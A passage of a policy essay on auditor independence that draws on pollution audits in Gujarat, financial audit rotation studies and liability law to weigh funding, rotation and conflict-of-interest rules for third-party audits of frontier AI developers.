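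About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution again and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with assigned auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollution. The journal article, however, reports that water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants also account for part of the overall effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1% of readings are capped.

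The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the Board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Plants responded to honest audits when an accurate report was likely to lead to punishment. Better audits of AI models would likewise have little effect on developers if nobody acted on bad results.

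### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced all parts of the new arrangement together, because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or accuracy pay.

When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants with assigned auditors but not at the other plants. Auditors chosen by the plants they audited also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of accuracy pay, and they call the evidence on back-checks tentative.

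Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If nobody had checked their readings, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting accurately. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to look lenient, because plants would still have chosen whom to hire. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of sampling might have skipped it.

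Extending the inequality from the second section makes the point clearer. Assignment brings s, the added chance of dismissal after an adverse report, close to zero. With s at zero, the auditor in that example would report the error however small the chance of exposure. But the plant can still offer a bribe. If B is the value of this or any other favour that depends on a kind report, and the auditor keeps it even if someone exposes the concealment, the auditor reports when

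q(V + L + R) ≥ sV + B.

With the earlier values (V = 50, L = 50 and R = 200), a 5% chance of exposure deters favours worth up to 15. A favour worth 30 raises the break-even chance to 10%, the same as before assignment. If back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 20%, the plant has to offer more than 60 to sway the auditor.

Assignment can also do some harm. An auditor who gets work by lottery gains few clients from a good reputation, so R may fall. If R fell to zero in the example, a favour worth just over 5 would be enough to sway the auditor at a 5% chance of exposure. Guaranteed clients also give the auditor less reason to get better at finding problems. Accuracy pay may have partly offset this in Gujarat, because a more accurate auditor earned more from the same number of plants.

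In 2012 the Board approved a reform based on the experiment, and it introduced the reform in early 2015, after the state's High Court agreed. Software now assigns the auditors, and the plants pay a fixed fee. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, an organisation that funded the experiment, reports that the Board had not started on-site back-checks by 2019 and that its officials read through the audit reports instead. A former official told 3ie that the Board had adopted only the suggestions it considered practicable. Gujarat kept the part of the reform that lowers s but left out the part that most directly raises q, which is a reason not to assume that the statewide scheme cut false reports by 80%.

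### Assignment in financial markets

Financial regulators have mostly let companies choose their own auditors, but South Korea's regulator designates the auditor of many listed companies for a limited term, after which the company chooses again. If the company may then hire the designated auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the company in the final year of the term, and s is no longer zero. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the company to choose a different auditor.

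The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, required the SEC to study a system for assigning rating agencies to mortgage securities and similar products, but the SEC did not set one up. Such a system would have removed the bias caused by ratings shopping, but not the errors that the agencies shared.

### Four sources of money for AI audits

In Gujarat's current scheme the plants still pay for their audits but don't choose who does them. AI developers could similarly fund their audits without picking the auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund to which the leading developers would contribute. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them. Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including governments, philanthropists and the businesses that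 use AI models. (They also suggest insurers.)

| Source of money | Who selects the auditor | Who can cut off the money | New dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | The managers of the fund | Lawmakers, or the developers if payment is voluntary | On whoever controls the fund's board |
| Government budget | A regulator or public agency | The legislature or a minister | On political priorities |
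| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, but the developer chooses whom to admit | Donors | On donors' opinions and the developer's goodwill |
| Business users | Large customers, perhaps as a group | The same customers | On companies that have already built on the model |

Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money. This would be quicker than waiting for a law, but developers that pay voluntarily can stop paying. If one company provided 40% of the fund's income, the managers who decide which auditors get work would hesitate to keep sending it an auditor it disliked. The company could then influence its auditor through them. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing their money, although they could still lobby for friendly board members. Koivula and Tlaie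 want both industry and civil society represented in the fund's governance, but this helps only if industry can't outvote the others on appointments.

If the government pays the auditor, the developer no longer controls the money. Public funding can also create a public body with its own experts. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. However, governments have their own interests, since they buy AI systems and may want a domestic developer to succeed. BaFin investigated the newspaper that had exposed Wirecard, a prominent German company. A publicly funded auditor may likewise find it easier to criticise a foreign developer than a domestic one.

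Philanthropy already pays for METR's work, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. Donors also can't force a developer to let an auditor in.

Before adopting a model, business users have a stronger interest than developers in learning about its faults. But once a hospital has built its records system around a model, it may not welcome news that the model is unsafe, just as an investor who owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded. Users are also likely to pay mainly for tests of the faults that affect them. A hospital has little reason to fund research into whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

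Of the four, a compulsory levy run by people the developers don't appoint seems best suited to regular audits. It provides steady income and stops developers from choosing their own auditors. But it needs a law that obliges developers to admit the auditors selected by the people who run the levy. Otherwise a developer could still reject an auditor by refusing access.

Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on alternative ways of paying auditors, so they don't recommend a particular one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. They rule out payment by the audited company at the third of their four assurance levels, where the auditor has continuing access and can examine any area of concern. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture would therefore keep that engagement below the third level, however thorough the work.

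### What a levy would cost

Brundage and colleagues estimate what audits would cost but stress that their figures are very uncertain. An audit at the first level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the second level $1 million or more. The third and fourth levels could cost several million dollars a year. The table shows what these sums would mean for three hypothetical developers, assuming one audit a year and taking "several million" as $5 million.

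| Yearly cost of the audit | Revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $1 billion | Revenue of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 (first level) | 0.6% | 0.06% | 0.006% |
| $1 million (second level) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $5 million (third or fourth level) | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The cost might matter to a small developer, though hardly to a large one. A levy can reduce the burden on small developers by charging each company in proportion to its size instead of the cost of its own audit. Suppose a fund audits two developers, one with $20 billion in revenue and the other with $500 million. Each audit costs $5 million, and back-checks on a fifth of the work add $1 million to each, so the fund needs $12 million a year, which a levy of about 0.06% of revenue would raise. The small developer would pay about $0.3 million for an audit that costs $6 million with back-checks, and the large one would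 pay the other $11.7 million.

The large developer would supply 98% of the money from this levy, so it could close the fund by leaving if payment were voluntary. Sharing the cost in the fairest way therefore makes compulsory payment more important.

The estimates may also be far too low. Anthropic's planned investment in the Accenture arrangement averages at least $200 million a year, which is 40 times the $5 million in the table. The arrangement may include much more than an audit. But if a thorough audit did cost that much, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would have to spend 2% of its revenue on one, and many smaller developers couldn't afford an audit of their own.

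Revenue is also an imperfect basis for a levy. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a company that doesn't prioritize selling its models. A levy on revenue would collect little from such a developer even if its internal models were dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie avoid this problem by suggesting a levy of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that leading companies spend $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year, enough for two to ten of the $5 million audits.

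A levy on capital spending could charge two developers very different amounts for training equally powerful models, because a company that builds a data centre records capital spending, while one that rents the same computers records a running cost. Charging for all the computing a developer uses, owned or rented, would treat them more equally. But the fund would then have to verify how much computing each developer had used, which METR could not do for Anthropic in 2025.

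### Limits on income from one client

A simpler rule would let the developer choose and pay the auditor, but limit how much of the auditor's income may come from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields typically set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

The inequality shows what such a limit could achieve. Suppose liability is zero, rents are proportional to fees, and an auditor would lose all its clients if exposed. V + R is then the auditor's total rent, and the break-even chance of exposure is s multiplied by the client's share of income. With s = 0.6, an auditor that earns half its income from one client reports only if the chance of exposure is at least 30%. This threshold falls to 9% if the client provides 15% of income, and to 6% at 10% of income. The limit therefore makes a large difference to an auditor with one dominant client. But if the real chance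 of exposure is 5%, even an auditor within the 10% limit would conceal the error.

Very few companies develop frontier AI. An auditor needs at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay within a 15% limit on income from any one client, and ten to stay within a 10% limit. A commercial auditor that earned equal fees from the five companies in METR's pilots would have to earn at least a quarter of its income elsewhere under the 15% limit, or half under the 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit for this reason, and add that auditors could also work for AI companies that aren't at the frontier.

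More work elsewhere would make the auditor more financially secure but might make it worse at its main job. A firm that spends half its time testing customer-service chatbots has less time to learn how to detect deception in the most capable models. The rule would also push auditors to take on new clients quickly in a field that lacks experienced staff.

A limit on income would also be misleading for the two kinds of auditor that Anthropic has admitted. Accenture would pass easily because Anthropic is one of its many clients, but Arthur Andersen would also have passed with Enron. To be useful, the limit would have to apply to the team or business unit that does the audit, whose jobs and bonuses depend on that client. METR would pass too, because the limit covers only income and not access.

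The rule would also need rewriting if a central fund paid for the audits, because an auditor might then get its whole income from the fund, which looks like dependence on one payer. Counting income by the company audited, whoever pays, would solve this.

### Bans on other business

A ban on other business between auditors and the companies they audit would deal with the favours a company can offer or withhold outside the audit. A full ban for AI auditors would go further than section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act or the European Union's fee cap, because it would also cover joint sales, partnerships and investments.

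Accenture would fail this test because of its joint sales with Anthropic. In the worked example, if a harsh report cost Accenture 30 in lost sales, the break-even chance of exposure would be 10% even if Anthropic could never dismiss the firm. Ending the partnership would remove this pressure, but a levy or random assignment would leave it in place.

The limit on income from one client and the ban on other business favour different kinds of auditor. Large professional firms have enough clients to meet the income limit, but they are also the firms most likely to buy, resell or advise on a frontier developer's products. Specialist testers can avoid such business more easily, but the income limit is harder for them to meet because they have few clients. With so few developers to audit, enforcing both rules strictly could leave almost nobody eligible.

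Brundage and colleagues suggest letting large firms and specialists combine their skills through subcontracts or joint teams, with one lead auditor responsible for the result. The strictest rules could then apply to the lead auditor. For example, they would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit, but let other participants hold shares if they disclose them. Many AI experts own shares in frontier developers, and former employees of private companies may be unable to sell theirs quickly. Under this rule, a specialist with shares could still run a narrow technical test without deciding the audit's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the lead auditor could merely sign off on a conflicted subcontractor's work.

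A ban also needs to define business sensibly. An audit firm that pays the normal price for a chatbot subscription doesn't have much to lose by criticising the developer. Free access to expensive models, such as METR receives, is a larger favour. A fund could buy access for auditors at the normal price, so that a developer couldn't take it away after an unwelcome report. The developer would still control access to unreleased models unless the law required it to let auditors use them.

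### Whether developers can work with auditors they did not choose

The main objection to assigning evaluators is that a developer could get unsuitable ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier AI for safety. A lottery might pick a team that can't recognise a dangerous result. The developer would also have to show its most valuable secrets to strangers, some of whom might later work for a competitor. A developer that picks its own evaluator can look for skill and discretion, and its employees may speak more openly to people they already know.

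Some of these problems are easy to fix. A fund can limit its pool to auditors who have shown they can do the work, as the Gujarat researchers did by using certified auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when they need time to learn about a client, because frequent reassignment would be wasteful. But there must be enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat already had enough when it introduced the reform. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh did not, and 3ie reports that both states considered the Gujarat model but made no changes.

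Governments could also employ some of the experts directly. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine settings, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, to work out who should audit advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests most critical to safety, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that need only ordinary use of the model. The paper estimates that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees under this arrangement. That could be as many people as now work in the field, so a government that hired them quickly might leave private auditors short of staff.

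The concern about secrets justifies a limited right to object. A developer should be able to reject an auditor who has leaked information or works for a rival. If it can also reject one candidate without giving a reason, some of the old bias returns. In the example with three honest rating agencies, suppose the seller knows their estimates, rejects the lowest and accepts a random choice between the other two. The average published share is then about 76.7% instead of the correct 75%, a bias half as large as when the seller chooses freely. Requiring the developer to give its reasons to the fund would avoid this.

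Brundage and colleagues also describe ways for a developer to protect its secrets without choosing an auditor it already knows. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on monitored devices, and only some of them need to see the most sensitive material. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to share confidential information.

The developer's goodwill is harder to arrange. A pollution auditor can collect a water sample with little help, but an AI auditor needs engineers to explain which tests exist and what the logs mean. A developer that resents its auditor can answer every question slowly and literally, as Wirecard's managers did with KPMG's document requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without adequate reason. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, but it works better against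 outright refusal than delay.

Gujarat's back-checks and accuracy pay would also be difficult to copy for AI audits. A large gap between two teams' measurements of the same chimney suggests that one of them is wrong, but two competent teams testing an AI model may try different things and reach different results. If auditors lost pay whenever a second team disagreed, they might stick to standard tests and leave out an unusual finding that the second team could miss.

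Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever employs the inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A fund could do something similar by having a separate team train a model with a known hidden fault and asking auditors to find it. Because the fund would know the right answer, it could reward auditors who found the fault without punishing honest disagreement about real models. Such tests would measure skill better than independence, because an auditor has no reason to protect a model that belongs to nobody. The fund would still have to repeat some of the auditors' work on real developers' models to find out whether they go easy on those developers.

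## Rules on rotation: limiting how long an auditor may stay

Unlike a system that assigns auditors, mandatory rotation lets a company choose its own auditor, but the company must switch to a new one after a set number of years. Supporters think auditors grow lenient when they stay too long. Opponents reply that a new auditor knows less about the company. Regulators have disagreed for decades about how to weigh these concerns.

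### Changing the partner or the firm

A rotation rule can apply to the lead partner, who runs the audit, or to the whole audit firm. The United States requires only a change of partner, so a firm can keep a client indefinitely. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) traces the partner rule to 1978, when the limit was seven years. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act cut the limit to five.

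The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change both their audit partner and their audit firm. The partner must leave after at most seven years. The firm must leave after at most ten, under a rule that took effect in June 2016. The official reason, quoted in guidelines from CEAOB, the committee of EU audit supervisors, is the "familiarity threat", the danger that auditors who know a client well will trust it too readily.

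The ten-year limit has large exceptions. A member state can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or 24 if it appoints a second firm to share the audit, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 European countries that allowed an extension after a tender, 15 of them for a full ten years. Germany tightened its limit after the collapse of Wirecard, which EY had audited for years.

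A tender is a much weaker measure than a forced change of auditor. The current auditor may win the tender, so it still has a client rent to protect. The company can also use the tender to drop a strict auditor without having to explain a dismissal. In the inequality, V stays high, and s, the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, may rise as the tender approaches.

### What an end date does to the auditor's incentives

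Rotation lowers V only when the end date is near. The auditor in the earlier example makes a profit of 10 a year and expects to stay five more years, so V is 50. Under a ten-year limit, V stays at 50 for the first five years, then falls by 10 a year and reaches zero in the tenth. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the auditor reports an error only when V is below about 22.7, which happens in the last three years.

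A shorter limit increases the share of the time that the auditor is honest, but also the share that it is new to the client. Suppose an auditor discovers 50% of serious errors during its first three years with a client and 80% after that. The table shows the percentage of errors that outsiders would hear about. In the third column, R also falls, as it would under a rule that covered every company.

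| Limit on the firm | 5% chance of exposure, R unchanged | 5% chance of exposure, R also falls | 15% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Ten years | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| Five years | 42% | 32% | 62% |
| Three years | 50% | 17% | 50% |

When the chance of exposure is 15%, the auditor would report every error it found even without a rotation rule, so rotation only reduces its knowledge. When the chance is 5%, an auditor with no end date conceals every error it finds, so even a newcomer who knows little is an improvement. The numbers are invented, but they show that people who agree about the learning curve can still disagree about rotation if they have different views of how often auditors conceal what they find. The third column also suggests that a very short limit can backfire, because an auditor about to lose all its clients anyway has little reason to protect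 its reputation.

The table leaves out two benefits that supporters claim. A new auditor may notice something that the old one had stopped questioning, especially if the old one had approved it. And according to Florio, an auditor who knows that a successor will review the files may work harder in the final year. Supporters expect larger benefits from changing the firm than from changing only the partner, since a new partner may hesitate to criticise a colleague at the same firm.

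### Firm rotation in Italy

Italy has required companies to rotate audit firms since 1975, so it is the best place to study the effects of rotation. Under the older rules, auditors served three-year terms and could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Reforms in the mid-2000s replaced these terms with a single nine-year engagement.

Cameran, Francis, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors charged 16% less than normal in the first year while working 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. In later years they charged enough above normal to more than recover the initial discount. This pricing pattern is the low-balling that DeAngelo predicted, and the extra hours are evidence of the learning curve that Simunic and Stein said nobody had demonstrated. Departing auditors charged 7% more than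 normal in their last year and did not cut their effort.

The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later. Cameran and her co-authors concluded that the Italian evidence does not support mandatory rotation. It certainly shows that changing auditors has drawbacks. But the study compared early and late years under the same rotation rule, so it can't show how audits would have turned out without that rule.

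The end date may even have made audits better in the late years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, expected auditors to be more lenient in their first two terms, when they hoped for renewal, than in the third, when renewal was impossible. They judged quality by how conservative the accounts were, or roughly how readily a company recognises bad news. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* reports that, as they expected, quality was lower in both of the first two terms than in the third.

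Unfamiliarity with the company could explain weak auditing in the first term, but it explains the second less convincingly, because an auditor should know the company by the sixth year. The hope of renewal is a better explanation. The American auditors whom Aier and colleagues studied also became stricter just before leaving. If this reading is right, Italy's older rules were wrong to make auditors seek renewal twice. The single nine-year engagement keeps the end date and removes both renewals, but it protects the auditor only if the company can't dismiss it early.

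### Inferring the effects of rotation from long tenure

Most countries have never required firm rotation, so researchers often study how audit quality varies with tenure, the number of years an auditor has stayed with a client. Of the 80 studies in Florio's review that dealt only with firm rotation, 52 came from countries that had never required it. Many of those 52 used tenure as a substitute for rotation.

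Using evidence from voluntary auditor changes to predict the effects of forced rotation is risky. A company with honest accounts has little reason to change its auditor, while one that wants to hide something may keep looking for a more accommodating firm. Long tenure could therefore coincide with good accounts even if it did nothing to improve the audit. Forced rotation would also remove auditors who were doing well, which voluntary changes rarely do.

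In Florio's full set of 128 studies on partner and firm rotation, 43 had favourable results, 41 unfavourable, 33 neutral and 11 mixed. The studies cover different rules in different countries and measure different things. Florio found that their conclusions depended on these differences, so the near-even split doesn't mean that rotation has no effect.

### Changing only the partner

The evidence for changing partners is somewhat better. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese data that outsiders normally can't see on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors get a company to make before it publishes its accounts. They found better audits in the years immediately surrounding a forced change of partner, as one would expect if audits improve both when a partner expects a successor and when a new partner takes a fresh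 look.

*Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) examines 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audits improved in the three years after a change of partner, but not in provinces where a few large audit firms dominated the market. They also did not improve where the legal system was more developed, so the benefit may be smaller in countries that already have other ways to discipline auditors.

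How a firm rotates its partners also matters. *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality* (2025) examined audits signed by two partners and found that replacing one at a time consistently went with better audits than replacing both at once, with the largest difference in the first year. The obvious explanation is that the partner who stays can teach the newcomer, but the newcomer may also pick up that partner's habits. CUHK Business School describes a related concern in China, where close connections between outgoing and incoming auditors raise doubts about whether rotation works.

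Requiring both partners and firms to rotate can leave some partners little time to learn the job. The EU's limits of seven years for partners and ten for firms can leave the second partner with three years. Italy's limits are seven and nine, so a partner who takes over in the eighth year has only two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2026) found worse audits under the partner with the shorter term. Such a partner gains less from studying the client and faces less scrutiny from a successor. An end date therefore reduces the temptation to conceal errors, but also the incentive to look for them.

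Studies comparing audit firm rotation with partner rotation disagree. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024) cites two of them. In a study of Italy by Horton and colleagues, only changes of partner improved audits. In a South African study, changing the firm altered what auditors disclosed about the most important matters in an audit, while changing the partner did not. The change in disclosure does not necessarily mean that the audits improved.

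### Early assessments of the European rule

Europe's rule is too recent to judge with confidence. An audit engagement that began in June 2016 reached its ten-year limit only in June 2026, and many countries allow an extension to 2036 if the company puts the audit out to tender. Florio found no study published by late 2022 that covered Europe after the reform.

A newer study by Mnif and Bouassida compares European listed companies before and after the reform. *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, a summary by the EU-funded project EUTRUST, reports that companies made smaller discretionary accruals after the reform, which suggests that auditors gave managers less room to adjust profits. But longer audit relationships also went with smaller accruals, which doesn't support a rule designed to shorten them. The reform also changed the rules on consulting fees, audit committees and auditors' reports,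 so the overall improvement can't be attributed to rotation.

Regulators also hoped that mandatory rotation would give smaller audit firms a chance to win large clients. But it could instead favor the largest firms, which can best afford to keep bidding. Thomadakis (2025) reports in *A decade of EU audit reform* that the number of auditors has fallen significantly and that a few firms still dominate. Rotation may not have caused this, but it has evidently not opened up the market.

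Cameran and Pettinicchio (2026), in *Auditor rotation*, conclude from the most recent research that firm rotation has "limited or negative effects" on audit quality and that partner rotation may be a more balanced solution. That seems a fair summary for financial audits, but researchers mostly measure ordinary accounting quality, such as accruals, because catastrophic frauds are too rare to compare statistically. A rule that made the average audit slightly worse could still be worth having if it ended one fraud like Enron's early, and these studies would probably miss that benefit.

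### Why the United States dropped firm rotation

American regulators considered firm rotation twice. In 2003, after Enron's collapse, the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, concluded that rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve independence, given the cost of changing auditors and the knowledge lost with each change. The office advised waiting to see how the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms worked.

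In 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question with a discussion paper that presented firm rotation as a way to make auditors more sceptical. It received 684 letters about the paper, and most opposed the idea. The PCAOB never made a formal proposal or held a vote. In 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The House vote alone did not make the bill law, but it showed how little support rotation had in Congress.

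Florio's account suggests that the idea failed because of opposition rather than a bad trial. The objections about cost and lost knowledge were reasonable, and the Italian fee data later supported them. But companies would have had to pay for the changes, and audit firms would have lost clients they expected to keep, so the number of hostile letters is weak evidence about whether rotation would have protected investors.

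### Applying rotation to AI auditors

No AI auditor has been inside a frontier developer long enough to overstay. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI lasts four months and Transluce's lasts six weeks. Like Italian auditors in their first term under the older rules, these evaluators are still learning and hope to be invited back. At this stage, guaranteeing them a longer term would probably do more for their independence than limiting how long they may stay.

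A limit may become useful sooner for AI auditors than in accounting, though. An American partner who serves for five years completes five annual audits. An AI auditor who reviews a new model every four months would complete five in 20 months, and an embedded evaluator also sees the developer's staff every day. Friendships and earlier judgements can therefore accumulate quickly. Some of the auditor's knowledge also becomes outdated quickly, because details of last year's model may not apply to this year's. Knowing which engineer to ask and which logs are reliable stays useful for longer, and a new auditor would have to learn it from scratch.

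Rotating the whole organisation would be difficult. Few other organisations could take over, and the developer would have to reveal its secrets to each replacement, which might then go to work for a competitor. The Chinese result on concentrated markets suggests another problem, although it concerns partners. If only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, they will know each other well and expect to inherit one another's clients. A new auditor might hesitate to expose its predecessor's mistakes if the predecessor will soon be checking the new auditor's work.

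Bank supervisors instead rotate individual examiners while the supervising agency stays in place. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to these examiners, but Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. In comments that Global Security Mag published on October 16, he pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, while METR has six people at Anthropic. He expects keeping up with documents to take most of the six people's capacity, so that some things go unreviewed.

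A small team also makes rotation harder. Replacing all six members at once would lose everything they knew about the company. Replacing two a year would give each person a three-year term and always leave four who already know the company, similar to the staggered partner changes that were associated with better audits.

Rotating individuals deals with familiarity and with people's reluctance to criticise their own earlier work, but METR would still depend on future access, so V would not fall. It admits as many new people as firm rotation does, an average of two a year for a team of six on three-year terms, though they would all be under one employer's confidentiality rules. But METR also assesses OpenAI, and a developer would understandably object if someone who had just spent three years inside Anthropic started work at OpenAI the following week. METR would need to leave a gap between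 the two postings, which would be expensive for a small organisation.

### Two auditors at once

A company can also appoint two auditors at the same time. The EU allows joint auditors to stay for up to 24 years, treating the second firm as a partial substitute for rotation because each firm sees enough of the other's work to object.

The second auditor mainly raises q. Suppose the first auditor has found an error and, without a second auditor, would face a 5% chance of exposure for staying quiet. If a second, independent auditor has a 40% chance of finding and reporting the error, the first auditor's chance of exposure rises to 43%, far above the 10% at which the auditor in the earlier example reports. The gain disappears if both auditors share a blind spot, or if both want to keep the client and each expects the other to stay quiet. Each may also assume that the other has done the tedious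 work.

OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this protection, because they have different jobs. Transluce can't expose an error by Apollo if it never looks at the same evidence. Repeating all of the work would use up scarce experts, but a fund could ask a second team to repeat a randomly chosen fifth of the first team's work, the proportion that the engineering colleges rechecked in Gujarat.

For now, the most practical combination seems to be a long fixed engagement with staggered changes of staff, plus a second organisation that repeats part of the work. This would preserve more knowledge than frequent firm rotation and reveal secrets to fewer organisations. As more competent auditors appear, the two organisations could serve fixed terms that end at different times, so that one always knows the developer when the other is new. Both would need protection from dismissal, because otherwise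 the developer could keep the more agreeable one.

### Staff who move between auditors and developers

An organisation can refuse a developer's money while its employees hope to work for that developer. Suppose a job at the developer would bring an evaluator an extra $600,000 over several years. If she has a 10% chance of an offer, and a harsh report would reduce it to 2%, writing that report costs her $48,000 on average. Her employer loses nothing, so a rule on the organisation's fees or tenure would not address her incentive.

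Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial relationships and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between an auditor and a developer it audits. A year's wait makes a hoped-for job at the developer less valuable to the auditor's staff and gives the developer time to fill the post with someone else. It also makes people who move from a developer to its auditor less likely to have to judge a system they recently built or a team they recently managed.

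China lets audit partners return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* found that partners who returned tended to treat the client more favourably than other partners did, judging by how often they issued modified opinions. Two years may therefore be too short to end a close relationship. But companies may also invite back the partners who were lenient to begin with, in which case a longer wait would not change how those partners behave.

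Long cooling-off periods would make it harder to recruit auditors in a field with so few specialists. A talented engineer might refuse to join an auditor if she had to wait two years after leaving before taking a better-paid job at a developer. A central fund could pay her during the wait, which would be better than having the developer that wants to hire her do it. The rule could also be narrower for people who move from a developer to an auditor, barring them from auditing projects they worked on for as long as those projects continue, and from auditing the rest of the company for a shorter time.

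A waiting period doesn't remove the conflict of interest that comes from owning shares. An evaluator who still holds $3 million of stock in a developer she used to work for loses $60,000 if her report lowers the stock's value by 2%, however long ago she left. Disclosing the shares lets readers know about the conflict but doesn't change her incentive. A blind trust, which manages a person's investments without telling her what it holds, wouldn't help if the developer were private and the trust couldn't sell the shares, because she would know it still held them.

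Moving her to a competitor's audit only reverses the bias, because bad news about the competitor could make her own shares more valuable. It would be better, if the developer's rules permit it, for her to agree on a price with a buyer now and hand over the shares when a sale becomes possible. She would then receive the same amount whatever she wrote.

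## Rules on liability and insurance: making the auditor pay for failure

Limits on fees and tenure reduce what an auditor can gain by pleasing a client, while liability raises what it can lose if someone later exposes a bad audit. The client can sue over careless work, investors and lenders can sue over money they lost by relying on the report, and the state can fine or prosecute the auditor. But managers who falsified the accounts are unlikely to sue an auditor for missing the fraud, and the SEC charged the auditor in only 17% of the cases that Kedia and colleagues studied. Much of the pressure on auditors therefore has to come from investors, and American law has made it hard for them to sue.

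### Investors who never hired the auditor

In February 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of about $1.07 million. Stern was insolvent. Cardozo (1931) explained in *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* that a Stern employee had written a fictitious $706,843 below the total that customers owed, and a junior accountant at Touche had added it in without checking. Touche supplied 32 numbered copies of the balance sheet, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares relied on one copy when it lent Stern money. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576.

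Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, accepted that the audit could be found negligent but ruled that Ultramares could not recover for negligence. He feared that a single slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Nine years earlier he had held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans who overpaid because of their mistaken certificate. The whole purpose of the weighing was to inform the buyer, whereas Touche had worked mainly for Stern's benefit and did not know who would read its report.

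Under this rule, an auditor is liable for carelessness when writing for one known lender but not when writing for thousands of strangers. *Liability of Accountants to Third Parties for Negligence and Deceit* (Shampaine, 1931) objected that the wide reach of the harm was a reason to recognise a duty, not to limit it. Some American states later let more readers sue for negligence. But Cardozo's worry was reasonable too, since few firms would do audits if one junior employee's mistake could ruin them.

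The New York Court of Appeals did allow Ultramares a new trial on its fraud claim, because an auditor can commit fraud by certifying something as fact without knowing it to be true, even if the auditor believes it. In *State Street Trust Co. v. Ernst*, the court added that a reckless misstatement or a refusal to see the obvious could be enough for fraud.

Liability for negligence deals with unconscious bias better than liability for fraud does. In a negligence claim, the court asks what a competent auditor would have done, so an auditor who sincerely overlooked a problem can still lose. Fraud depends on the auditor's state of mind. A fraud claim may therefore catch an auditor who deliberately looked away, but it will miss much unconscious bias, as the criminal law did in Andersen's case.

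### Narrower suits in America and capped damages in Germany

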